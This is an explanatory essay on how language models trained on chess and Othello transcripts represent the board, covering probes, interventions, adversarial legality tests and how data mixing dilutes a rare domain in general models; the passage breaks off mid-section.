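# Do General-Purpose Language Models Encode Games and Other Structured Domains as Well as Specialised Models Do?

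## The question and what "encode" means

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. The best-known ones learn from a huge mixture of web pages, books and code, but the same kind of network can learn from anything written as a sequence, including the moves of a board game. Since about 2021, researchers have trained small language models only on chess or Othello games and looked for signs that they keep track of the board. These models receive only lists of moves, but in several cases the researchers could work out the position from the numbers the network computes internally.

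Whether large general-purpose models hold the position equally well is a separate question. Suppose two models receive the list of moves from a chess game that has reached move 20, when many pieces have moved or been captured. The first, Chess-GPT, is a specialised model, meaning that it learned from one structured domain and nothing else. It has at most 50 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Karvonen (2024) trained it from scratch on 16 million Lichess games in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. The second is a general model, perhaps a thousand times larger, that learned from mixed text in which chess games were a tiny share. Does each model internally represent what is now on each of the 64 squares, and how often is it right?

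### Tokens, layers and activations

Both models learn by next-token training. They take in text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, in Chess-GPT, single characters. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure doesn't include the rules of chess or any mention of a board.

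To make a prediction, the model turns each token into a list of numbers (512 in Chess-GPT), which each layer updates using the lists for earlier tokens. These numbers are called activations. The model's parameters are fixed after training, but it computes new activations for every input, so any record it keeps of a particular game would be in the activations.

General models come in two forms. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which produces a chat model. Given only a list of moves, a base model tends to extend the game, while a chat model may just as well reply with a comment on the game or a question about what the user wants.

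### Two games and two notations

Much of the research uses Othello because its rules are short. Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move must pass, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the player who placed it may not be the one who owns it now.

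A transcript is the written list of a game's moves. For chess the usual format is PGN (Portable Game Notation), as in `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`: White moves a pawn to e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, White moves a knight to f3. The notation gives the knight's destination and leaves out its starting square, which the reader has to work out. FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a single position instead. After those three moves it reads

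`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

The long first part describes the board row by row, starting from Black's side, with capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The `b` means that Black is to move, and the rest records castling rights, any possible en passant capture and two move counters. Together, these make up the board state, which is what stands on every square plus the other facts that determine which moves are legal next. A FEN string gives the board state directly, but a model reading a PGN transcript has to work it out from the moves, so the interesting tests start from transcripts.

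### Decodable, used, and reflected in behaviour

The claim that a model "encodes the board" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The weakest reading is that the board state is decodable, which means that a probe can recover it from the activations. A probe is a separate classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the model's internal numbers. To build one for chess, researchers run the finished model over thousands of games without changing it, record the activations at a chosen point in each move, and pair each record with the true position, which an ordinary chess program supplies. For every square they then fit a table of weights. In Karvonen's set-up the formula is

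P = softmax(A · W)

where A is the list of 512 activations, W is a 512 × 13 table of weights, and softmax is a function that turns 13 raw scores into probabilities. The 13 classes are an empty square and the six kinds of piece in each colour. Sixty-four such probes read the whole board at one layer, and their accuracy on games that played no part in fitting them is the result.

A probe of this form is linear, meaning it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. This restriction is deliberate because, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a sufficiently powerful non-linear probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. Its success would then not show that the model had worked out the board. The position is not a linear function of the moves, so when a linear probe succeeds, the model has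 presumably done most of the computing.

Even then, the model may not use the information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond uses it. The second reading of "encodes" therefore requires that the model use the state, meaning that changing the state changes the model's output.

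An intervention, a deliberate change to the activations while the model runs, can test whether the model uses the information a probe reads. Suppose Chess-GPT is about to move a white pawn from c2. The c2 probe's 512 weights for "a pawn of mine stands here" define a direction in the space of activations. Karvonen subtracts a multiple of that direction, leaves the written transcript unchanged, and samples new moves. If the model relies on what the probe reads, its moves should now be legal on a board without that pawn. If the probe has only found information the model doesn't use, the model should go on moving the missing pawn. The share of moves that were legal on the altered board rose from about 41% to 92%, which is hard to explain unless the model depends on the representation.

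The third reading requires only that the model's output fit the true position, which one can check without looking inside the model. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used a notation that writes each move as a start square and an end square. They gave a chess model the sequence `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1` and looked at which end square it predicted for the bishop on f1. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model is not tracking the piece's type, since bishops do not move sideways. A prediction of g2 would suggest that it is not tracking the white pawn on that square.

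Good behaviour is the easiest of the three to observe, especially in commercial chat models whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, but it reveals the least about what happens inside the model. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that late in Othello games, their model often identified the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Most empty squares are legal moves near the end of a game, so a simpler rule may be enough to identify them without the full board.

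Success on both board decoding and legal moves can also mislead. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on real championship games. That model predicted a move after one opening but ruled it out after another that led to the same board. Cao et al. conclude that a model can score almost perfectly on both tests while probably relying on memorised patterns in the sequences. The model trained on random legal games did not have this fault, so the finding shows what the two tests can miss and does not apply to Othello models in general.

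On the mainstream philosophical accounts that Millière and Buckner summarise, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about it, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can also be wrong. This further condition can be tested in board games. If a model represents a knight as being on the wrong square, a probe should find it there, and the model's illegal moves should be the ones that this mistake would produce.

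### Why "as well as" needs a measure

Probe accuracy depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with how good the model is, so comparing a chess model's probe accuracy with a general model's does not reliably show which one encodes the game better. When Nanda and colleagues labelled Othello squares as black, white or empty, linear probes classified about 75% of them correctly, but accuracy on the same network reached 99.6% when they relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player to move.

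It also matters where in the text the probe reads the activations. Partway through a move such as `Nf3`, there is no definite position to recover. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore read the board only at the full stops in a PGN string, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses the last token of each move. Part of any probe score also does not depend on the model's training. Probes fitted to a copy of Chess-GPT with random parameters still classified about 75% of squares correctly. For this kind of reason, Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score means little unless we know what simple features of the input would achieve alone.

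Accuracy also depends on whether it is counted by square or by board. Most papers report per-square accuracy, the share of single squares read correctly. But a player needs the whole board, and whole-board accuracy, the share of positions in which all 64 squares are right, can be far lower. If a probe reads 99.2% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it would get the whole board right about 60% of the time (0.992⁶⁴). At 97% per square, that falls to about 14% (0.97⁶⁴). Two models with these per-square scores would look nearly equal, but one would get the whole board right about four times as often as the other.

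| Squares read correctly | Wrong squares per board, on average | Boards fully right if errors were independent | Range that the per-square figure allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.92 | 14% | 0% to 97% |
| 99.2% | 0.51 | 60% | 49% to 99.2% |
| 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% | 74% to 99.6% |

The last column shows that per-square accuracy only loosely constrains the share of boards that are perfect. At 99.2% accuracy, a board has 0.51 wrong squares on average. If no board had more than one wrong square, 51% of boards would contain an error and 49% would be perfect. If the errors all fell on a few boards with every square wrong, 99.2% of boards would be perfect.

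Real errors cluster, which pushes whole-board accuracy above the independent estimate. When the probe puts a chess piece on the wrong square, it usually gets two squares wrong, the one where the piece is missing and the one where it appears. Errors also cluster in parts of a game. Nanda and colleagues, for example, saw accuracy fall towards the end of Othello games. If half of all positions were read perfectly and the other half at 98.4% per square, the average would still be 99.2%, but about 68% of boards would be fully right instead of 60%. The calculation therefore shows that small per-square error rates can leave many boards with mistakes, but it cannot replace a count of perfect boards.

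Easy squares also inflate the average, because an empty square or a rook that has not left its corner takes little tracking. When Karvonen, Wright and colleagues excluded empty squares and the starting arrangement, the F1 score of their linear probe on a chess model fell from 0.99 to 0.98. F1 penalises both missed pieces and false alarms. The drop was small because the model tracks the board well, but it could be much larger for a model that mostly knows how a chess game begins.

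### Why the comparison matters

Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models merely reproduce statistical patterns in text or build internal models of the situations the text describes, often called world models. They began using board games to study this question because a game's "world" is small and its true state is always known. Mitchell calls two studies of Othello perhaps the most widely cited evidence for world models in large language models. These are the paper by Nanda and colleagues and *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Othello-GPT.

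Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 words, each a square on the board, and has never processed a sentence. Yet the literature readily extends results about it to language models in general. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, frame their hypothesis as one about "LLMs trained on Othello move sequences". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, present the result as a clear case of a large language model keeping track of a changing world, but later warn against overgeneralising from it because Othello is a closed system with perfect information. Mitchell concludes that the good evidence comes from narrow domains and that the claim for large language models still lacks strong support.

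Li and colleagues closed their paper by asking whether a language model whose training data happened to include game transcripts would represent the board in a similar way. Millière and Buckner give two conditions for a text model to acquire such a representation: the text must contain enough information to build it, and the pressure to predict the next token must be strong enough to make building it worthwhile. General and specialised models differ most on the second condition. Nearly every token in Chess-GPT's training data was easier to predict with a representation of the position. The same is true of only a tiny fraction of a general model's data, so representing the board poorly barely worsens its predictions overall. However, the general model has far more parameters available, and its training text may include rule books, annotated games and FEN strings, none of which were in Chess-GPT's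 training data.

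## What models trained only on games encode

Models trained only on games show how well a network can represent a board when it doesn't have to use any of its parameters for other data. A general model would have to meet that standard. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the same eight-layer network. One version learned from 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides picked legal moves at random. The other learned from human championship games. Two online archives supplied about 140,000 of these, and a fifth went into the test set. Neither version received the rules or any information about the board's geometry, such as the fact that C4 and B4 are neighbours.

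On new games, the version trained on random play ranked an illegal move first in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this. Othello has four possible first moves, so when Li and colleagues repeated the training without any game that opened at C5, they removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences that were not in the model's training data.

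To look for a board, they first fitted linear probes that labelled each square black, white or empty, but these worked badly. They then tried a probe with an extra layer, which could combine activations non-linearly. After the network's seventh layer, this probe mislabelled only 1.7% of squares. Mitchell warns that a non-linear probe might work out the board by itself. However, an untrained network also carries traces of the moves, and the same kind of probe mislabelled 26.2% of squares after that network's seventh layer, so training must have added most of what the probe needed.

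| Version of Othello-GPT | Illegal move ranked first | Squares misread by a linear probe (black/white/empty) | Squares misread by a two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The probe columns give the lowest error across all layers. The probe was most accurate for squares that had last changed a moderate number of moves earlier, and less accurate for squares that had just changed or had not changed for a long time.

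Li and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this board. To change the disc the probe reads on E6 from white to black, for example, they would keep the probe's weights fixed and adjust the activations in small steps until the probe read black, then let the network continue. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer draws on the unedited activations of earlier moves and partly restores the white disc. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

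Flipping one disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board allows N moves, the model's N most probable moves should be those N, and the researchers counted each wrong inclusion and each omission as an error. Over 1,000 positions the model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, so a model that only matched familiar sequences would have had nothing to match. The average in those cases was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions.

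### Mine and yours

Nanda noticed a neuron in Othello-GPT which suggested that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The failure of the linear probes had at first suggested a more complicated, non-linear representation. The neuron was active on one player's turns when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on the other player's turns when D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the mover's own. The network predicts moves for both sides, and the rules of Othello are the same for both once the colours are swapped, so "mine" and "yours" are simpler labels than "black" and "white".

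A linear probe cannot recover black and white from these labels because the colour depends on a product. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The network stores m = s × c, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The colour is therefore c = s × m, but a linear probe can only compute weighted sums. A black disc gives m = 1 on Black's turns and m = −1 on White's, so any weight on m helps in half of the positions and hurts in the other half. A two-layer probe can compute the product, which is probably why it succeeded.

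The linear probes' error rates fit this account. A linear probe can easily read whether a square is occupied, because that depends only on whether someone has played there. On average, about 47% of squares hold a disc. A probe that identified the occupied squares but got their colour right only by chance would misread half of them, or about 23.5% of the board. The linear probes on the two trained networks misread between 20% and 24%.

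With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's moves by shifting its activations along a single direction. So if a probe finds no board in a general model, the model may still encode the position in terms that the probe's labels don't match.

### Chess-GPT

Karvonen tested whether these results carry over to a harder game and to human play. He trained two networks on the 16 million Lichess games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. The larger network won 64% of its games against the chess engine Stockfish 16 on its weakest setting, which has a playing strength of roughly 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorised games.

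He fitted one set of 64 linear probes for White's moves and another for Black's, which builds in the distinction between "mine" and "yours". On 10,000 unseen games, the probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the larger network and 99.1% for the smaller one. By the calculation in the previous section, even the higher figure could mean an error on up to about a quarter of boards. Probe accuracy peaked after layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one, so the deeper network spread the computation over more layers and encoded the board somewhat more accurately.

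Results on the original board suggest that Karvonen's pawn-erasing edit, described in the previous section, changes what the model represents on the square rather than only discouraging it from moving that pawn. With the edit in place, only about 85% of the larger model's moves were legal on the original board, because it sometimes moved other pieces onto the square where the pawn still stood. In one of Karvonen's examples, the queen on d3 can move to c2 once the c2 pawn is gone. If the edit only discouraged pawn moves, the model should still treat c2 as occupied. However, the edit also made the model's other pawns less distinct to the probes, which may account for some of the illegal moves that remained on the altered board.

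Human games also contain information that random games lack, such as how good the players are. Strong players and beginners often choose different moves in the same position, so a model can predict the next move better if it estimates the players' strength. Karvonen fitted a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the larger network and about 70% accurate on untrained ones.

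The model also uses this estimate. Karvonen computed the average difference between activations in high-skill and low-skill games and added it to the model's activations during play. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3% in this set of games, while subtracting the difference cut the rate to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding the difference raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen tentatively suggests that random opening moves look like weak play, so the model goes on to predict weak moves. Poor play in a strange position is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost track of the board. The same caution applies to general models, whose training data contain games by players of every level.

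### How many games it takes

The championship version of Othello-GPT was much weaker than the version trained on random games, and Nanda and colleagues had little success when they tried their linear methods on it. Karvonen suspected that it had seen too few games. His chess model was trained on about 120 times as many games, also played by humans, and it represented the board clearly. A model can therefore learn a good board representation from games that aren't random. This doesn't show that too few games caused the problem in Othello, because the game and the notation also differed.

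Experiments that vary only the number of games give cleaner evidence. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games from one database of good-quality chess. The tests used positions 51 to 100 moves into a game and left out pawns. In one test, described earlier, the model completes a move from its start square. That square held either the piece that actually moved next or another piece that could have moved. The second version is harder because a sensible player might have no reason to move that piece.

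To test directly whether the model could locate a piece, they also trained a second version in which a letter for the moving piece, such as N for a knight, appeared before randomly chosen moves. At test time, the transcript had no piece letters until a final N, and the model had to name the square of a knight that could move.

| Training games | Finds a piece of the given type | Legal destination, piece that moved next | Legal destination, another piece |
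|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 91.9% |

When trained on few games, the model was far better at locating pieces than at moving them legally. Choosing a legal destination also depends on how the piece moves and what blocks its path, which probably explains why it took more data to learn.

Larger networks did not make up for a shortage of training games. When trained on 15,000 games, a 24-layer network gave a legal destination for the piece that moved next only 67.8% of the time, less often than the 12-layer network. It did slightly better than the smaller network only when trained on 50,000 games or more. A large network can fit a small training set without learning rules that carry over to new games. A general model's situation is not quite the same, since most of its parameters are used for other text, but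 the result is a reason not to assume that its size makes up for having seen few games.

With 15,000 training games, the extra piece letters raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4%, even though the test transcripts contained none. With 200,000 games, they made almost no difference on the same test. A general model may benefit similarly from text that gives the pieces' positions, such as an annotated game, although Toshniwal and colleagues trained only on moves and piece letters.

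Training on more games continues to help well beyond 200,000. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity trained the same 12-layer design on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal chess games. When the models played Black against an opponent that moved at random, they made at least one illegal move in 95%, 85% and 67% of games respectively. Going by these results, a few hundred thousand games can be enough for mostly legal moves in ordinary play, but reliability in unusual play is still improving at several million.

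### Legal moves from a faulty state

A model can make legal moves at a high rate and still have the wrong board state. Suppose White's rook leaves h1 and later returns. White can no longer castle on that side, even though the pieces may stand where they did before. A model that misses this has the wrong state, but its next move will rarely reveal the mistake, because few moves depend on castling.

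Vafa and colleagues (2024), whose championship Othello model treated two routes to the same board differently, made this point in general terms. As Balogh and Jelasity summarise their argument, even a completely wrong model can predict the next token with high accuracy, so a test has to compare how the model treats whole sequences. Generative models failed their tests. Their method works only for games that can be written as a fixed list of states and transitions, and the researcher must choose how probable a move has to be before it counts as one the model allows.

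Balogh and Jelasity avoid that choice by looking only at the model's top move. They call a model sound if its top move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample refutes soundness. To find one, they let an attacker play White. On each turn, the attacker checks how the model would respond to every legal move and plays the one after which the model gives the most probability to an illegal reply.

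None of the 24 models tested, which covered six sets of games and four training methods, was sound. The models trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, but the attacker forced an illegal move in close to 100% of games against most of the 24. The attacker succeeded much less often against two models that learned to predict the next token in the 16 million Lichess games. The ordinary version made an illegal move in about 39% of games, and a version that also learned to report the board did so in about 35%. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games, so random training data did not protect against this attack.

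These percentages are per game, so they look worse than per-move rates. If a model moves legally 99.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it would make at least one illegal move in about 14% of 75-move games, even without an attacker. The ordinary Lichess model's 39% is well above that, but it still means the model nearly always moves legally under attack.

The Lichess model may also have done well because it steers games towards familiar positions. To check this, Balogh and Jelasity started games with random legal moves instead of openings from the training data. The attacker got the model to make an illegal move in 67% of games after 20 random moves, and in 86% after 60. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the model made an illegal move in 50% of games after 60 random moves, up from 11% after a familiar opening.

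### Random games and unfamiliar boards

A model can make an illegal move because it tracks the board incorrectly or because it misapplies the rules to the correct board. Two further experiments separate these causes. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) tested only tracking. Its networks receive the moves of 10 million Lichess games and learn to give the full position after each move, without ever predicting one. The position has 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the side to move, castling rights, en passant and the two move counters. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 are right.

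This is easier in one respect than the task Chess-GPT faced, since the network receives the correct board as a training signal at every step. The scores therefore show what a transformer of this size can learn about tracking under favourable conditions, and a model that learns only from moves may well track the board less accurately. The largest transformer, with about 37 million parameters, produced these results on 10,000 test games of each kind:

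| Test games | Single labels right | Exact state | Games exact at every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | over 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.6% |
| Random legal games cut to human lengths | 99.96% | 97.38% | 76.6% |
| Random legal games at full length | 99.33% | 72.93% | 4.9% |

The training data contains 23% of the positions in the human test games, but when Walker and Lyons removed those positions, the exact score was still 99.95%. The random test games combine moves in new ways, but every move in them also appears somewhere in the training games, so unfamiliar moves cannot explain the lower score on random games.

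Many of the errors in the last row are due to game length. The human games average 69 moves, counting each player's move separately, and the random ones average 328. In full-length random games, the transformer got 99.99% of positions exactly right near the start, about 90% after 80 to 100 moves, and 38% after 320 to 340. Beyond 400 moves it was almost never exactly right. Some of these errors are in the move counters, not the pieces, but even judged on the 64 squares alone, the transformer got the whole board right only 81% of the time.

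Recurrent networks can track the game state more accurately than transformers. Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, which update a running summary with each move instead of looking back over the whole transcript. At about 8 million parameters, all three had the exact state in at least 96% of positions from human games, compared with 74% for the transformer. The gap on human games disappeared at larger sizes, but on random games of human length the best recurrent network still led, with 99.0% to the transformer's 97.4%. Most general models are transformers, so a modest shortfall in their tracking could come from the architecture rather than their mixed training data.

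Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how a model chooses moves when it doesn't have to track the board. Their 270-million-parameter transformer receives each position as a FEN string. They trained it to choose the move Stockfish preferred in about 528 million positions. They removed from the training data every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and then tested the model on such positions and on stranger ones.

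On familiar positions, every move the model chose was legal. On positions with extra pieces or shuffled starting rows, between 96% and 99.6% were legal. All four of its illegal moves on the puzzles with extra pieces involved a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its own king. The hardest set had only the two kings, up to 15 white knights and up to four white rooks on the board, and 90% of the model's moves there were legal. The quality of its moves fell much more. On the knights-and-rooks boards, it found Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time.

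So a transformer can learn rules of movement that transfer well to unfamiliar boards, provided it is given the board as input. The comparison with the tracking results is rough, because Mészáros and colleagues used a far larger network and tested it on different kinds of board. Still, it suggests that when a model given only the moves makes errors in an unusual game, its tracking of the board is a likely source.

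### One board or many local rules

Some researchers doubt that these models represent the board as a unified whole. Balogh and Jelasity cite the post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 et al., 2024) as showing that Othello-GPT's model of the game is fragmented. On this view, the network has a large collection of narrow rules instead of a general procedure for updating a board. Each rule is tied to a few squares or a particular pattern of moves. One might be "if C4 has just changed hands and D4 is empty, then B4 is probably mine". Together, the rules give the right answer in nearly every game that resembles the training data, and a probe that sums their outputs finds what looks like a single board.

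The neuron that led Nanda to the mine/yours labels could be one such rule. It appears to respond when three squares on one diagonal are, in order, empty, held by the opponent and held by the player to move. That pattern is enough to make the empty square a legal move, but it covers only one line out of many. The neuron doesn't show whether the model uses a shared board, because Othello's rule for legal moves is itself a long list of such patterns. A perfect player could check each line separately and still read all the discs from one shared board.

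Intervention experiments are the main evidence that later parts of the network use an internal board, however that board is produced. If narrow rules led straight from moves to predictions, with no board in between, editing the board that a probe reads should have scattered or negligible effects. Instead, when Li and colleagues flipped a disc, the predictions changed to fit the new position almost exactly, even on impossible boards. When Karvonen erased a pawn, the model began to move other pieces onto its square.

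However, an intervention shows only how the network uses its representation of the board, not how it computes that representation from the moves. Narrow rules could compute it and write their results to a shared representation that the rest of the network reads. This would explain why interventions succeed on ordinary games while accuracy falls on random and adversarial ones, which contain combinations the rules were not fitted to.

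Balogh and Jelasity go further and argue that the models mostly do not use the board they encode. Their attack chose White's moves to make the board probe as wrong as possible, but it forced relatively few illegal moves. When the Lichess model did move illegally under this attack, the move was legal on the probe's version of the board only 19% of the time. If a mistaken board caused the illegal moves, most of them should have been legal on that board. Training a model to report the board alongside its next move also hardly improved its soundness.

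These results fit poorly with a simple world-model account, but an important limitation is that the probes read only the network's last layer. In Chess-GPT the board was clearest about three quarters of the way through the network. By the last layer, the network may have already used the board and begun choosing a move, so a board that is still readable there could be a leftover with no further effect. The successful interventions changed earlier layers, so both sets of findings can be right.

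Many of the models in the same experiments also failed abruptly once a game ran past 150 moves, the longest in their training data. The researchers take this as a sign that the models lack an abstract board that would work at any length. But networks of this design learn a separate set of numbers for each place in the transcript, and the numbers for places beyond the training limit get no training, so even a model with an excellent internal board would probably fail there.

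A more direct test would edit the middle layers of a chess model during a random game, shortly before it makes an illegal move. If the probe finds the correct board and the model still responds properly to edits, the model is misapplying the rules. If the probe finds a wrong board and the illegal move would be legal on it, the model has lost track of the game but is still using its internal board to choose moves.

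## What happens to a rare domain in a mixed training set

A general model may be trained on as many chess games as Chess-GPT was, but they are mixed with news, novels, code and other web text. Dilution is the loss in how well a model learns one domain caused by other data sharing the training run and parameters. The most careful experiments on dilution use invented facts instead of games, so they are only indirect evidence about chess.

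### How other data crowd out a small domain

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average prediction error, or loss, over all the tokens it reads. If a share r of those tokens comes from chess, the average is

L = r · L_chess + (1 − r) · L_other

The training algorithm computes each update from a batch of tokens, and chess influences the update roughly in proportion to its share of the batch. If r is 0.01% and a batch holds four million tokens, on average only 400 of them come from chess, which is one or two games. The other tokens push the parameters in directions unrelated to chess and may undo some of what the model has learned about it.

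A model can still learn a domain that makes up a small share of its training data, because small updates add up over a long training run. Competition for parameters can be a more lasting problem. Suppose a good representation of the board would lower the loss on chess tokens by 0.5, which is a large improvement. If chess makes up 0.01% of the tokens, the average loss over the whole mixture would fall by only 0.00005. If using the same parameters to store facts about geography would lower the average loss by more than that, training will favour geography, unless the model has enough parameters for both.

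### Exposure, mixing ratio and capacity

When people call chess a tiny fraction of a general model's data, they are describing the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that come from chess. This ratio doesn't measure the model's exposure, which is the number of games it is trained on, counting repeats, or its capacity, which is how much its parameters can store.

If a general model is trained on ten trillion tokens and one billion of them are chess, the mixing ratio is 0.01%. If each game has about 70 moves, counting both players' moves, and each move takes four tokens, the billion tokens would hold about 3.6 million games. The table shows how the three quantities can change independently.

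| Training run | Chess tokens read | Mixing ratio | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 0.01% | 1× |
| Ten times as much other text | 1 billion | 0.001% | 1× |
| Every chess game repeated ten times | 10 billion | 0.1% | 1× |
| Larger model, same data | 1 billion | 0.01% | 10× |

In the second row, the games' share of the training set falls tenfold, but the model still trains on the same games. If only the number of games mattered, the extra text would do no harm. The model also trains on plenty of games, since 3.6 million is 18 times the largest training set in Toshniwal and colleagues' experiments, and their model already made mostly legal moves. The argument that dilution does harm therefore depends on whether a smaller share hurts when the number of games stays the same.

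### Useful facts among junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) separated the two experimentally. They wrote short biographies of invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects, employers and places of work. Because the facts are random, a model can only learn them by storing them, and the researchers could calculate how many bits of information it had stored.

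In the first experiments, models trained only on biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter at best when each fact appeared 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. Because there was no other data, the difference came only from how often the models saw each fact.

Then they made the useful biographies one eighth of the training tokens and filled the rest with biographies of 100 million other people. Each of these other people appeared less than once on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. The researchers made training eight times longer, so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Even so, the amount the model stored about the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20.

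| Filler (seven eighths of tokens) | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, compared with 100 appearances and no filler |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | up to 20 times less |
| 100 million people | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people | 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | the same |
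| 100 million people, useful texts marked | 100 | 2 times less |
| 100 million people, useful texts marked | 300 | the same |

The kind of filler mattered as much as the amount. When the other seven eighths repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the filler did not reduce the number of useful facts the model learned. Real web text lies somewhere between this case and filler that never repeats, because it contains both heavily repeated text and details that appear only once.

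In the last two rows, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography. The token contained no information about the person, and nothing in the training procedure marked it as a sign of quality. The model still learned to prioritise those biographies, and the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The researchers compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page, and suggest that developers add such addresses to their training documents.

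Chess games may not need a marker. In this experiment the useful and useless texts were both biographies in the same style, so without the marker the model could not easily tell them apart. A PGN file looks like almost nothing else on the web. *ChessGPT* (2023), a project that collected chess games and writing about chess, describes the headers at the start of the file, which hold information about the game. Even a bare move list is easy to recognise. The 20-fold loss is therefore probably too pessimistic for chess, and the marked condition is the closer comparison.

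### Thresholds in model size and mixing ratio

Allen-Zhu and Li's filler was mostly impossible to learn. Ordinary web text is full of learnable patterns, so it competes for capacity throughout training. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this case by mixing synthetic biographies with real web text. They trained models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and counted how many biographies each one memorised.

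With the mixing ratio fixed, small models memorised almost none of the biographies, but above a critical size, models suddenly memorised most of them. This critical size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the training data. When the researchers fixed the model size and raised the biographies' share instead, the model learned almost none of them until the share reached a critical ratio, after which the number memorised climbed quickly. The researchers call these jumps phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing at a particular temperature. When models train on biographies alone, the amount they store grows smoothly with model size.

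More training did not make up for being below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model still remembered almost none of them after about 3,000 repeats. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 1,000 appearances were nearly enough to offset the effect of the junk. The results probably differ because of the filler. Random junk slows learning but contains little worth storing, whereas a small model can put all its parameters to better use on web text than on biographies.

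Exposure stops being a good guide to what a model learns when the mixing ratio, r, is low enough. As Gu and colleagues lowered r, the number of training steps needed to memorise a fixed number of biographies at first grew in proportion to 1/r, so halving the ratio doubled the training and kept the exposure constant. At still lower ratios, the required training grew exponentially or faster, so the same exposure was no longer enough to memorise the same number of biographies.

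Gu and colleagues explain the jumps as a packing problem. A model with limited capacity reaches the lowest average loss by storing whatever reduces that loss most per bit of capacity.

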